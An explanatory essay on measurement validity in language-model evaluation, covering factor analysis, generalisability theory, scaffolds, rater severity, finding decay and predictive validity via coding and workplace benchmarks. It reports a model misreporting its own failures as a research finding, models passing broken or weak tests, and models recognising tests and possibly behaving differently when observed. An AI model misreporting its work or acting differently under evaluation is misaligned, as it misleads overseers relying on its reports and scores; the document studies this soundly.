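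The researchers define the abilities first instead of naming factors after the fact, so the validity of the approach depends on the rubrics. Agreement between raters shows that people understand a scale, but not that the demand it describes makes questions hard for language models. The selection rule also lets other demands be as high as the one under study, so a model may fail a level-4 science question because the question also requires level-4 reasoning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that better predictions would require more questions with only one or two demands. The 15 language models they tested, of which OpenAI's o1 was the most capable, are also far behind current ones, and the scales need harder levels to measure newer models.

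### Is a factor a real ability?

Statistical programs output factors as sets of numbers, which researchers then name. The sign of a factor is also arbitrary. In Ai2's analysis of HarmBench, for example, a lower value on the safety dimension meant a safer model. Different sets of factors can fit the same data equally well. If models differ in reasoning and knowledge, one factor for each fits exactly as well as one for their sum and one for their difference. Programs choose between these sets using mathematical rules that favour easily interpretable tables, so the chosen factors may not be the real causes.

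The name given to a dimension can also overstate what the benchmarks measure. Many of Ai2's safety benchmarks reward refusing, so "caution" might be as accurate a name for its first dimension as "safety". The difference matters to a clinic, which wants safe answers but also needs an assistant that will discuss paracetamol. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' "refusal strictness" is a better name because it describes what the models did. How finely to divide abilities is also partly the researchers' choice. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divides mathematics alone into 35 abilities, all defined in advance, whereas Ai2 uses two dimensions to describe reasoning and safety together.

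Results also depend on which models and questions the researchers include. Zhou and colleagues note that the factors changed within months between the studies by Burnell and by Ilić and Gignac. Public leaderboards contain many slightly altered copies of the same model, which provide less information than the same number of distinct models would. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found evidence of *local dependence*, which means that answers to some questions remain related after the analysis has accounted for ability. For example, a model that misreads a passage will probably miss both of two questions about it. The usual forms of item response theory assume that there is no local dependence, and a group of related questions can look like an extra ability.

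The clinic would face a similar difficulty if it ran a factor analysis on its own rubric. Suppose nurses score two hundred of the assistant's answers on ten criteria, and one factor explains most of the variation. The managers might call that factor clarity, but it could just as well be the difficulty of the message, since complicated messages probably get worse answers on every criterion. Because the data cover only one assistant, the factor describes how that assistant's answers differ from each other, not how the assistant compares with another.

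Even a perfect fit doesn't prove that a factor exists as a single ability. For example, three benchmarks could depend on three unrelated skills, the first equally on skills 1 and 2, the second on skills 2 and 3, and the third on skills 1 and 3. Each pair of benchmarks shares one skill, so each pair correlates at 0.5. A single factor with loadings of 0.71 reproduces these correlations exactly (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5), although no skill affects all three benchmarks. The factor is still useful for summarising and predicting scores, but Borsboom and colleagues would deny that the benchmarks measure a common attribute, because no common attribute causes the scores.

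Experiments can help decide between these explanations. In this example, training a model on skill 1 would raise its scores on the first and third benchmarks but not the second, whereas improving a common ability would raise all three. Researchers could similarly test Ai2's safety dimension by training a model to refuse requests for phishing emails. If the model also became better at refusing requests about weapons and harassment, and its reasoning scores stayed the same, that would support a common tendency. If only its answers about phishing changed, the dimension would probably be a collection of separate habits that developers usually train together.

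## How far do results hold across prompts, formats, raters, set-ups and time?

Changing any facet of an evaluation, such as its questions or answer format, can change a model's score and rank. *Generalisability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a method for working out how much each facet affects scores and how many versions of each facet an evaluation should include.

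### Splitting up the variation in scores

The evaluator first decides what the scores should distinguish, such as fifty language models. The evaluator then lists the facets, such as items and formats, and the conditions of each that would have been equally acceptable. Together these conditions form the *universe of admissible observations*. Setting its boundary requires thinking about the construct. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for researchers who use language models as raters, points out that a reworded instruction with an extra criterion is a different instrument, not just a different prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires rewordings to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

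Suppose every model answers every item in every format. Some items are hard for all the models, which lowers every model's score but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking changes only if conditions affect models differently, for example if one model loses ten points when the answer options are removed and another gains two. Statisticians call this an interaction between model and format. Generalisability theory treats each score as a sum of such effects, and the variance of each effect is a *variance component*.

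A *G-study* (generalisability study) estimates the components from scores collected under several conditions of each facet. A *D-study* (decision study) then uses them to predict how reliable other designs would be, including ones that nobody has run. The *generalisability coefficient* is

G = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(relative error))

and in this design

σ²(relative error) = σ²(model × item)/n_i + σ²(model × format)/n_f + σ²(residual)/(n_i × n_f).

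Here n_i is the number of items and n_f is the number of formats. The residual contains whatever the other effects don't explain, such as random differences between two runs.

In an invented example with scores in percentage points, the variances are 40 for models, 400 for the model-by-item interaction, 20 for the model-by-format interaction and 600 for the residual. The models' long-run averages then have a standard deviation of about 6 points.

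| Design | Answers per model | Relative error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one format | 100 | 4 + 20 + 6 = 30 | 40/70 = 0.57 |
| 1,000 items, one format | 1,000 | 0.4 + 20 + 0.6 = 21 | 40/61 = 0.66 |
| 100 items, four formats | 400 | 4 + 5 + 1.5 = 10.5 | 40/50.5 = 0.79 |

Using ten times as many items helps less than adding three formats, and it requires more than twice as many answers. Even with infinitely many items, a single format could not give a coefficient above 40/60 = 0.67. Averaging over 100 items reduces the variances of 400 and 600 to 4 and 6 but leaves the model-by-format variance at 20, so that variance is not negligible even though it starts out much smaller than the other two.

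The generalisability coefficient suits comparisons between models. If a decision depends on the score itself, such as whether a model reaches a pass mark of 80%, a hard format matters even when it is equally hard for every model. The *dependability coefficient* therefore also counts differences in item and format difficulty as error, so it can't be higher than the generalisability coefficient.

### Fixed and random facets

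A facet is *random* if the conditions in the study stand for a larger set, and *fixed* if they are the only ones that matter. The table treats format as random, but managers choosing between two assistants for the clinic can fix it at free text, because patients never send multiple-choice questions. A model that is unusually good at free text is better for these managers, so the model-by-format variance becomes part of what they want to measure. With 100 items and one format, the stable variance rises to 40 + 20 = 60, the error falls to 4 + 6 = 10, and the coefficient is 0.86.

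The data are the same as in the first row of the table, where the coefficient was 0.57. The higher figure is legitimate only for a claim about free text. A company that wants to say its model reasons better than a rival's regardless of format has to use the lower one.

### Prompts and formats

Findings differ on how much the wording of a prompt matters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by Mizrahi and colleagues on 25 tasks. In 15 of them, at least one pair of paraphrased prompts gave model rankings that correlated negatively. This is alarming, but the worst of many pairs will always look bad, especially if the models' scores are close. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) tested several models with three families of prompts and reports that prompts accounted for little of the variance, even including their interactions with the models. Evaluators who need to know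 how much wording affects their own results have to try several prompts.

The evidence on answer formats is more consistent. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. The table omits a fifth set, which had only ten questions.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +20 |
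| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +6 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9 |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, and not always in the same direction, so no single correction would make the two formats comparable. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while a model judge scored the open-ended ones, and either method could account for part of the gap. On MMLU, a few questions made little sense without their answer options. When Gringras removed three of these from the no-scaffold comparison, the gap fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

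For sycophancy, the format also changed the ranking. GPT-5.2 did best on multiple choice (57%, against 42% for Claude Opus 4.6), but Opus did best on open questions (75% against 60%). All five models scored higher on open questions, by 3 to 33 points. If we treat the questions as fixed, the variance is about 200 between models and 80 for the interaction between model and format, so the formula gives a coefficient of 0.71 for one format and 0.83 for the average of both. These estimates are rough because they rest on five models and part of the 80 is noise from having only 70 questions.

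Desai and colleagues compared different benchmarks and found evidence that they agree partly because they share a format. Gringras's experiment tests this more directly because the questions stay the same.

### Set-ups around the model

Evaluators usually send a question straight to a model, but many products wrap the model in a *scaffold*, software that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. In the main part of the study, Gringras compared direct questions with three scaffolds:

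- *ReAct* lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, which here were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- *Multi-agent* has a second copy of the model criticise the answer, after which the first may revise it once.
- *Map-reduce* has the model split the question into parts. Separate calls answer one part each without seeing the whole question, and a final call combines the results.

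Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks under all four conditions, giving 60,112 scored evaluations. Gemini 3 Pro's results do not include sycophancy. On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Both differences met the standard Gringras had set beforehand, which treated effects within two points as equivalent to no effect. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

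Much of this loss may be another format effect. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and when map-reduce split a question, the answer options rarely reached the workers, the calls that handled each part. Of the 150 map-reduce runs Gringras recorded, 75 started with recognisable options, but at most five inputs at any worker's position still contained them. When Gringras gave the options back to every worker on 200 questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. The clinic wouldn't suffer this particular loss, because its patients don't send answer options. But if it split a long message into parts, the call that works out the dose might not see that the patient is a child.

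Large effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in the averages. Under map-reduce, Opus did 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better, so the average barely changed. The multi-agent scaffold lowered scores on BBQ by about 8 points and raised them on TruthfulQA by about 4. On BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, probably because the critic's instructions to look for bias pushed the model towards answering "unknown". In a follow-up, stronger instructions to check for bias reduced BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral Large 2. A clinic that adds a checking step to its assistant should therefore repeat its tests, even though such steps make little difference on average.

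Gringras emphasises that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. The 15.1% mostly reflects some benchmarks being harder for every model, so it is less worrying than it sounds. For comparing models, the relevant figures are the 1.5% explained by differences between models and the 1.9% explained by interactions between model and benchmark. Because the interactions explain slightly more than the differences, which model looks safest depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

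These scaffolds were simple versions that Gringras wrote, and commercial ones may behave differently. Opus also helped to build the evaluation software, but map-reduce lowered safety by 5.6 points even when Gringras left out Opus's results.

### What an interval from 0.000 to 0.879 shows

Gringras estimated a generalisability coefficient of 0.251 for the average of the results, which a regulator might want to use as a single safety score for each model. At that value, only about a quarter of the variance in the averaged scores would reflect stable differences between models. The 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the average could be anything from useless to very reliable for distinguishing models.

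The interval is this wide mainly because only five models had complete data. Gringras used a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws five models at random from the five, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient each time. Only about 4% of draws contain all five models. The estimate also depends on which data are included. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and 0.00 before Gringras excluded faulty records.

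The study can't show whether the combined score is reliable. The coefficient was above 0.70 in 18% of the bootstrap draws, and the interval doesn't include all the uncertainty, because the bootstrap varied the models but kept the same four benchmarks. The coefficient also depends on which models are compared. If Gringras had added some much less safe models, the variance between models would have risen, which would have raised the coefficient without making the benchmarks any better.

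Gringras argues that nobody should use such a score to decide whether to release a model. That seems right, because anyone relying on a score needs evidence that it is dependable. A release decision usually depends on whether a model is safe enough, not on its rank, so the dependability coefficient would be more relevant, and it can only be lower. More testing would help only slowly. Gringras predicts a coefficient of 0.51 with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, six times as many combinations. If bias, truthfulness and over-refusal are different abilities, reporting them separately makes more sense than adding more benchmarks to an average.

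### How many prompts, judges and runs?

Kishore uses invented data to show how to plan a better design. In the example, 120 learners of English each write a request to a professor for more time. Three model judges score every request from 0 to 5, five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, which makes 7,200 ratings.

The usual check is to rerun the same judge with the same wording. Here the five runs agree closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 to 0.94. But this check can't detect quirks of that judge or wording, because they recur in every run. The D-study coefficient for a single rating, which includes such quirks as error, is only 0.74.

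| Wordings × judges × runs | Ratings per request | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Repeating runs is the worst use of the budget in this example, because the judges differ from each other about which requests are better far more than each judge differs between runs. Two wordings with two judges do better than five runs of one combination, and cost less. These numbers are only illustrative, so the clinic would need a small G-study of its own. Estimates from few judges will be imprecise: in Kishore's example, which has three, the 95% interval for the variance in severity between judges runs from 0.02 to 4.1. Wordings are cheaper to add than judges, and Kishore recommends six to ten, with two experts checking that they are equivalent.

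A high coefficient doesn't mean that the scores are valid. Kishore deliberately made all three judges favour longer requests. The theory counts anything the judges share as stable variance, so this bias raised the coefficient. The judges' average also correlated 0.88 with the average of three simulated human raters, which most researchers would find reassuring. Kishore could detect the bias only by checking whether the gap between the judges' and the humans' scores grew with length, which it did by 0.23 points for roughly every 9.5 extra words.

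### Strict and lenient raters

Human raters differ in *severity*: some consistently give lower scores than others. For *L2-Bench*, a benchmark of language-teaching tasks, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) had 221 practitioners from 45 countries rate the tasks and their scoring criteria from 1 to 5. Differences in severity accounted for 27% of the variance in ratings of how authentic the tasks were and 33% in ratings of how adequate the criteria were. In both cases, severity had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across raters.

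Edgell and colleagues take the remaining 67–73% as evidence that the practitioners recognised the same underlying quality. But that share includes both real differences between items and random error, and agreement on individual items was weak. The data support the finding about severity much better than the finding about shared standards.

The clinic's average score of 4.2 came from only two nurses, so it could easily be misleading if they were unusually severe or lenient. Suppose nurses differ as much as these practitioners did (a variance of 0.16) and everything else that affects a rating has a variance of 0.4. If the managers consider only the variation across the 200 answers, the standard error is √(0.4/200) = 0.04 points. If they want to estimate the average score that nurses in general would give, it is √(0.16/2 + 0.4/200) = 0.29, about six times as large. Scoring more answers would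 hardly reduce it. Having eight nurses each score 25 different answers would reduce it to √(0.16/8 + 0.4/200) = 0.15, with half as many ratings in total.

Severity matters less when comparing two versions of the assistant, provided the same nurses score both. If one nurse scores the old version and another scores the new one, a half-point difference may be due more to the nurses' severity than to any change in the assistant.

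Published rankings often leave out this kind of uncertainty. L2-Bench puts Claude Opus 4.7 first with 85.5% and GPT 5.4 second with 84.1%, each with an interval of about ±0.7 points. These intervals include only the uncertainty from the choice of 1,000 tasks. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the criteria or the model judge could be as large as the gap between the leading models.

### How long do findings last?

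Time differs from the other facets because evaluators can't draw a random sample of future models. Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in a particular direction, so averaging over past versions is a poor way to predict the next one.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, took 50 widely cited findings and repeated the tests behind them on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend across the models, then compared the effect size at the end of September 2026 with the original. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By this standard, 22 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted and 3 (6%) had become stronger.

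In one of the original studies, from 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. If we measure the effect by this percentage, the finding no longer holds once the figure falls to 11%. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely invent citations, though some still do.

Most of the findings that no longer hold concern tasks that models used to do badly, such as counting letters or finding a fact in the middle of a long text. Findings about preferences and judgement have lasted better. Three of them became stronger: judges favour their own outputs, models' praise follows the user's preference, and models asked for random numbers choose some numbers too often. Judges' preference for longer answers has weakened, which fits Norman and colleagues' evidence that it had almost disappeared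 in the judges they tested.

The 44% probably overestimates how quickly findings in general go out of date. Researchers often cite a finding because it exposed a striking failure, and developers have good reason to fix well-known failures. A trend across 20 models doesn't show what any particular model does, so the clinic's assistant may still have a fault that the average model no longer has.

Because publication is slow, many findings may already be out of date when they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), an analysis of 1,845 publications that compare language models, found that the models had a median age of 474 days when the results appeared online.

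### Expired findings and invalid measures

A finding can become outdated even if the measurement was sound, so *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends dating claims. If GPT-4o scored 68% on a test in September 2024, that remains true, but the claim that "language models score 68%" may become false. Likewise, Walters and Wilder's 55% figure still holds for the ChatGPT of 2023.

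An invalid measure gives a wrong answer from the start, even if no new models are ever released. When Gringras tested three commercial scaffolds with BBQ, the software left the answer options out of the prompt, so the models couldn't choose "unknown". The lack of "unknown" answers looked like strong evidence that the scaffolds made models more biased.

Evaluators can tell an outdated finding from a faulty measure by rerunning the old test on the old model. If the old model still shows the effect but a new model doesn't, the finding is out of date. If the effect disappears from the old model when someone corrects the prompt or the scoring, the measure was at fault. A new model's good score isn't conclusive by itself, because the test items may have been in its training data.

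However, the old model is often gone. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that named fifteen models in May and June 2026, ten of which were no longer available by mid-August. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counted 1,348 papers in which every closed model from a major provider had been shut down by June 2026, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service. So the clinic should save the assistant's full answers and the exact prompts as well as the scores. It can then apply a corrected rubric to the old answers after the supplier withdraws the model, although it can't find out how that model would have answered a corrected prompt.

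## Do scores predict how a model performs in real use?

The clinic can make its clarity score repeatable by using enough prompts, items and raters. The managers still need to know whether the score has predictive validity, which here means that patients are better off when the score is higher. Ecological validity doesn't guarantee this. Even if real patients wrote the messages, the nurses may score the answers for the wrong things.

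### Choosing the outcome

Before checking a forecast, the clinic has to choose an outcome measure, and any it chooses may also be invalid. It could count how many patients phone back, but complicated illnesses lead to both worse answers and more calls. It could interview patients about their instructions, but that would miss those who understand them and then forget. It could record how much time the nurses save, but that might go up while patients' understanding goes down. The clarity score may predict one of these outcomes well and the others badly.

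Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose that evaluators should measure *utility*, the change in what a person can do because they used a system:

U = C_after − C_before

Here C lists capabilities, such as making good decisions or remembering what one has learned, for a particular person with a particular goal. C_before can be the person's ability before they used the system, which shows lasting change, or their ability without help at the same later date, which shows how much the system helps in the moment. For example, a patient might take today's tablets correctly with the assistant's help but be no better at managing the next prescription alone.

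Patients often learn about their illness whether or not they have an assistant, so a before-and-after comparison can overstate the assistant's effect. The clinic can avoid this by randomly choosing which patients get answers from a new version and then interviewing both groups. If the new version raises the share of patients who state their instructions correctly from 70% to 80%, the clinic needs about 290 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

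Mondal and Bhardwaj support their proposal with 28 cases in which they find a gap between test results and usefulness. Epic's sepsis warning system, for example, had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alarms for 18% of patients. In another case, a health system's software predicted insurers' costs instead of patients' needs, and too few Black patients were enrolled for care. Such software can predict costs accurately and still misjudge who needs care. Neither system is a language model, and a collection made up only of failures can't be used to estimate how often good test results are misleading.

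Sometimes nobody can observe the outcome that a score is meant to predict. An employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have done the job, and past hiring decisions may be biased. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore used 186 job descriptions to construct pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all the other's relevant qualifications and some more. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the better applicant in 96% of these pairs. But the nine models they tested did not reliably decline to choose when two applicants were equally qualified. Castleman and colleagues consider good results on constructed pairs necessary but not sufficient for real-world validity, because most real applicants are harder to compare.

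An average can also be the wrong outcome to predict. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2, no longer a leading model, write 20 scripts, each of which had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 data sets. Eight scripts did about as well as middling entries by human experts in a 2016 competition. Three didn't run, and two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. If one dangerous answer would do more harm than a hundred clear answers would do good, the clinic should check whether its score predicts dangerous answers.

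### How noise and selection hide a relation

Suppose that models' true performance on a benchmark correlates at 0.8 with their true usefulness. Evaluators see only imperfect measurements of both, and random error in either one weakens the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

If two measures have a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, their observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.52. Statisticians call this reduction *attenuation*. An evaluator who has estimated the reliabilities, for instance with a G-study, can estimate the true correlation by dividing 0.52 by √(0.6 × 0.7), which is about 0.65.

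The corrected correlation is imprecise when the sample is small. With 20 models, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.52 runs from about 0.10 to 0.78. Dividing both ends by 0.65 gives 0.16 to 1.21. Since no correlation can exceed 1, we could conclude little more from the study than that the relation is probably positive.

Comparing only the best models weakens the correlation further, because their scores are so similar. For example, if the standard deviation of true benchmark performance is only 40% as large among the top models as among all models, and random errors stay the same size, those errors account for a larger share of the variation in scores.

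| What the evaluator compares | Correlation |
|---|---|
| True values, all models | 0.80 |
| Measured values, all models | 0.52 |
| True values, top models | 0.47 |
| Measured values, top models | 0.15 |

In all four rows, each extra point of true benchmark performance brings the same average gain in usefulness. But a researcher who tested only the leading models and found a correlation of 0.15 could easily conclude that the benchmark was worthless.

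Method effects can also inflate a correlation, for example when the same model judge scores both the benchmark and the outcome. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the true correlation is stronger than the observed one.

### Rating lessons and predicting what pupils learn

In March 2026, *Knowledge without Wisdom* compared language models' judgements of teaching with how much the pupils learned. Sixteen models read transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons from four American school districts and rated them on seven aspects of teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. The measure of learning was each teacher's *value-added* score, an estimate of how much more or less the pupils progressed in a year than expected from their earlier results and circumstances.

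For each pair of lessons, the researchers checked whether a model ranked them in the same order as the experts, and whether its order matched the value-added scores, which estimate how much each teacher's pupils learned. Models that agreed more with the experts did not agree more with the value-added scores. Many of them tended to give the higher rank to lessons from teachers whose pupils had learned less.

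The researchers also tested whether benchmark scores help identify better judges. They combined the models' ratings, giving more weight to models that had done well on benchmarks of teaching knowledge. The combined ratings matched pupils' learning no better, and often worse. Using only the lessons on which all the models agreed didn't help either.

Noise probably explains part of this. A value-added score covers a teacher's whole year, while a transcript covers part of one lesson, so even perfect judgements would correlate weakly with it. But random error pulls correlations towards zero and could make them negative only by chance. The sixteen models provide much less evidence against chance than sixteen independent studies would, because their ratings resembled each other more than they resembled the experts', and an unlucky sample of lessons would affect most of them in the same way.

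The models rated lessons but didn't teach any, so the results don't show whether benchmarks of teaching knowledge can identify a good tutor. They are a good reason not to judge teachers by model ratings without further validation.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Outcomes are more immediate in software. Programmers propose changes to a shared project as *pull requests*, and its maintainers decide whether to *merge* them into the project. SWE-bench Verified uses 500 past problems from such projects and counts a model's change, or patch, as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests.

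*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. They didn't know who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%.

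After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the standard error understates the uncertainty in its size because METR treats the 68% as exact. With only 47 patches, the true rate could be from about 54% to 80%, so the model with a raw rate of 34% could have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, but this result was weak and nearly disappeared when the analysis included only the leading model of each period.

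The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so the study doesn't show that models can't write acceptable code. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

In February 2026, OpenAI gave up on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. These faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%. The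 best published score was already 80.9%, leaving little room to measure real progress.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about the problems, and all three could reproduce parts of the original descriptions or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions.

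OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. They could do this because some tests check too little of what the task requires and accept incomplete solutions.

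### Building the maintainer's decision into the benchmark

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than twenty maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists *blockers* (faults that would rule out merging) and less serious criteria such as readability. A change with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Programs check most criteria, and a language model judges qualities such as style.

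One check runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty program. If they pass, they can't have detected the fault, so the model fails the check. In one task, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. An ordinary test would accept this because users would see the same text. The maintainer made it a blocker because the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed the function.

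Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. The new criteria emphasise thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. Eight models that had scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. The top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, kept their places, and the rank correlation between the versions is 0.83. The wider spread, which Cognition presents as an advantage, makes models easier to tell apart, but it helps predict performance in real use only if the new criteria reflect what maintainers care about.

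FrontierCode scores probably match maintainers' decisions more closely than SWE-bench Verified scores do, because maintainers wrote the criteria and the instructions are short, as they often are in real projects. But the score is still a prediction of a decision, based on fixed rules. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers found flaws in the original. FrontierCode may therefore reject changes that a busy maintainer would accept. A good test would be to use METR's method and have maintainers review a sample of patches without seeing the scores. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check them. *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry in Epoch AI's benchmark directory, labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

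### When a model recognises the test

Keeping the tasks secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. In one problem from OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 recalled an option from the software's release notes, decided to add it, and wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The instructions didn't explicitly call for the option, but the tests required it.

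This shows that the model was considering how someone would grade its work, but not that it would have left the option out if a customer had sent the same request. To find out, researchers have to compare what a model does on equivalent tasks with and without signs of a test, such as artificial names or a mention of scoring.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, this would harm predictive validity even if the items were new and the scoring perfect. The model might refuse a dangerous request more reliably, or check its work more carefully, when it expects to be graded. The score would then describe its behaviour under observation rather than in real use. Adding more items of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would recognise those too.

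The assistant could easily detect the clinic's test if two hundred messages arrived within a minute, all from "Test Patient". The simplest check is to score a random sample of the answers it has already sent to real patients. If these score much lower than the test answers, the assistant may have detected the test, or the real messages may have been harder. Sending copies of past messages through the normal system, one at a time and with realistic patient details, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

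### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how they and four other models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, and no model met the full standard on any task.

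The result shows that two models with the same index can perform differently in a particular workplace, but the size of the gap is uncertain. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported averages over only five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research. If the gap between two models varied across categories with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for an average gap of 17 points over five categories would run from about −8 to 42. The graders also came from a single organisation, and another employer might care less about the faults they marked down.

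In the October round, the previous versions of both models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65%. Fable may have improved a lot between versions, but with so few tasks, part of the change could be luck. Epoch also removes tasks that models have learned to do acceptably, as it did with a simple chart task. This keeps the test difficult, but the average then covers only work that models still do badly.

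Hong and colleagues warn against reading a 65% score as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met mainly the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, most of GPT-6 Astra's work may have been fine, but it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then wrongly reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

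A different model came first on another benchmark based on real work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. They chose the fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact and left out others, such as government and real estate. Neither ranking refutes the other, because GDPx and Epoch's tasks cover different work. A law firm would have to look at the results on the legal tasks, and a clinic would learn little from either benchmark.

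### Ranking set-ups by how well the ranking carries over

Few organisations can afford to observe real outcomes for every model. In June 2026, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, proposed a cheaper check for AI agents: see whether a ranking on one set of tasks predicts the ranking on tasks that the developers have not seen. They work on agents that help to maintain industrial equipment, and suggest three kinds of new task:

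- A random part of the same benchmark, which is the easiest case.
- A different type of equipment, for example hydraulic pumps after a ranking on chillers.
- The same questions with different wording, names or dates, or with irrelevant details added.

The correlation between two rankings describes a whole leaderboard, so it can't be used to rank individual agents. Patel and colleagues therefore suggest a score for each *configuration*, meaning a model together with its scaffold:

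score = α × (average performance) − β × (variation in rank across the new tasks) − γ × (spread of results between tasks)

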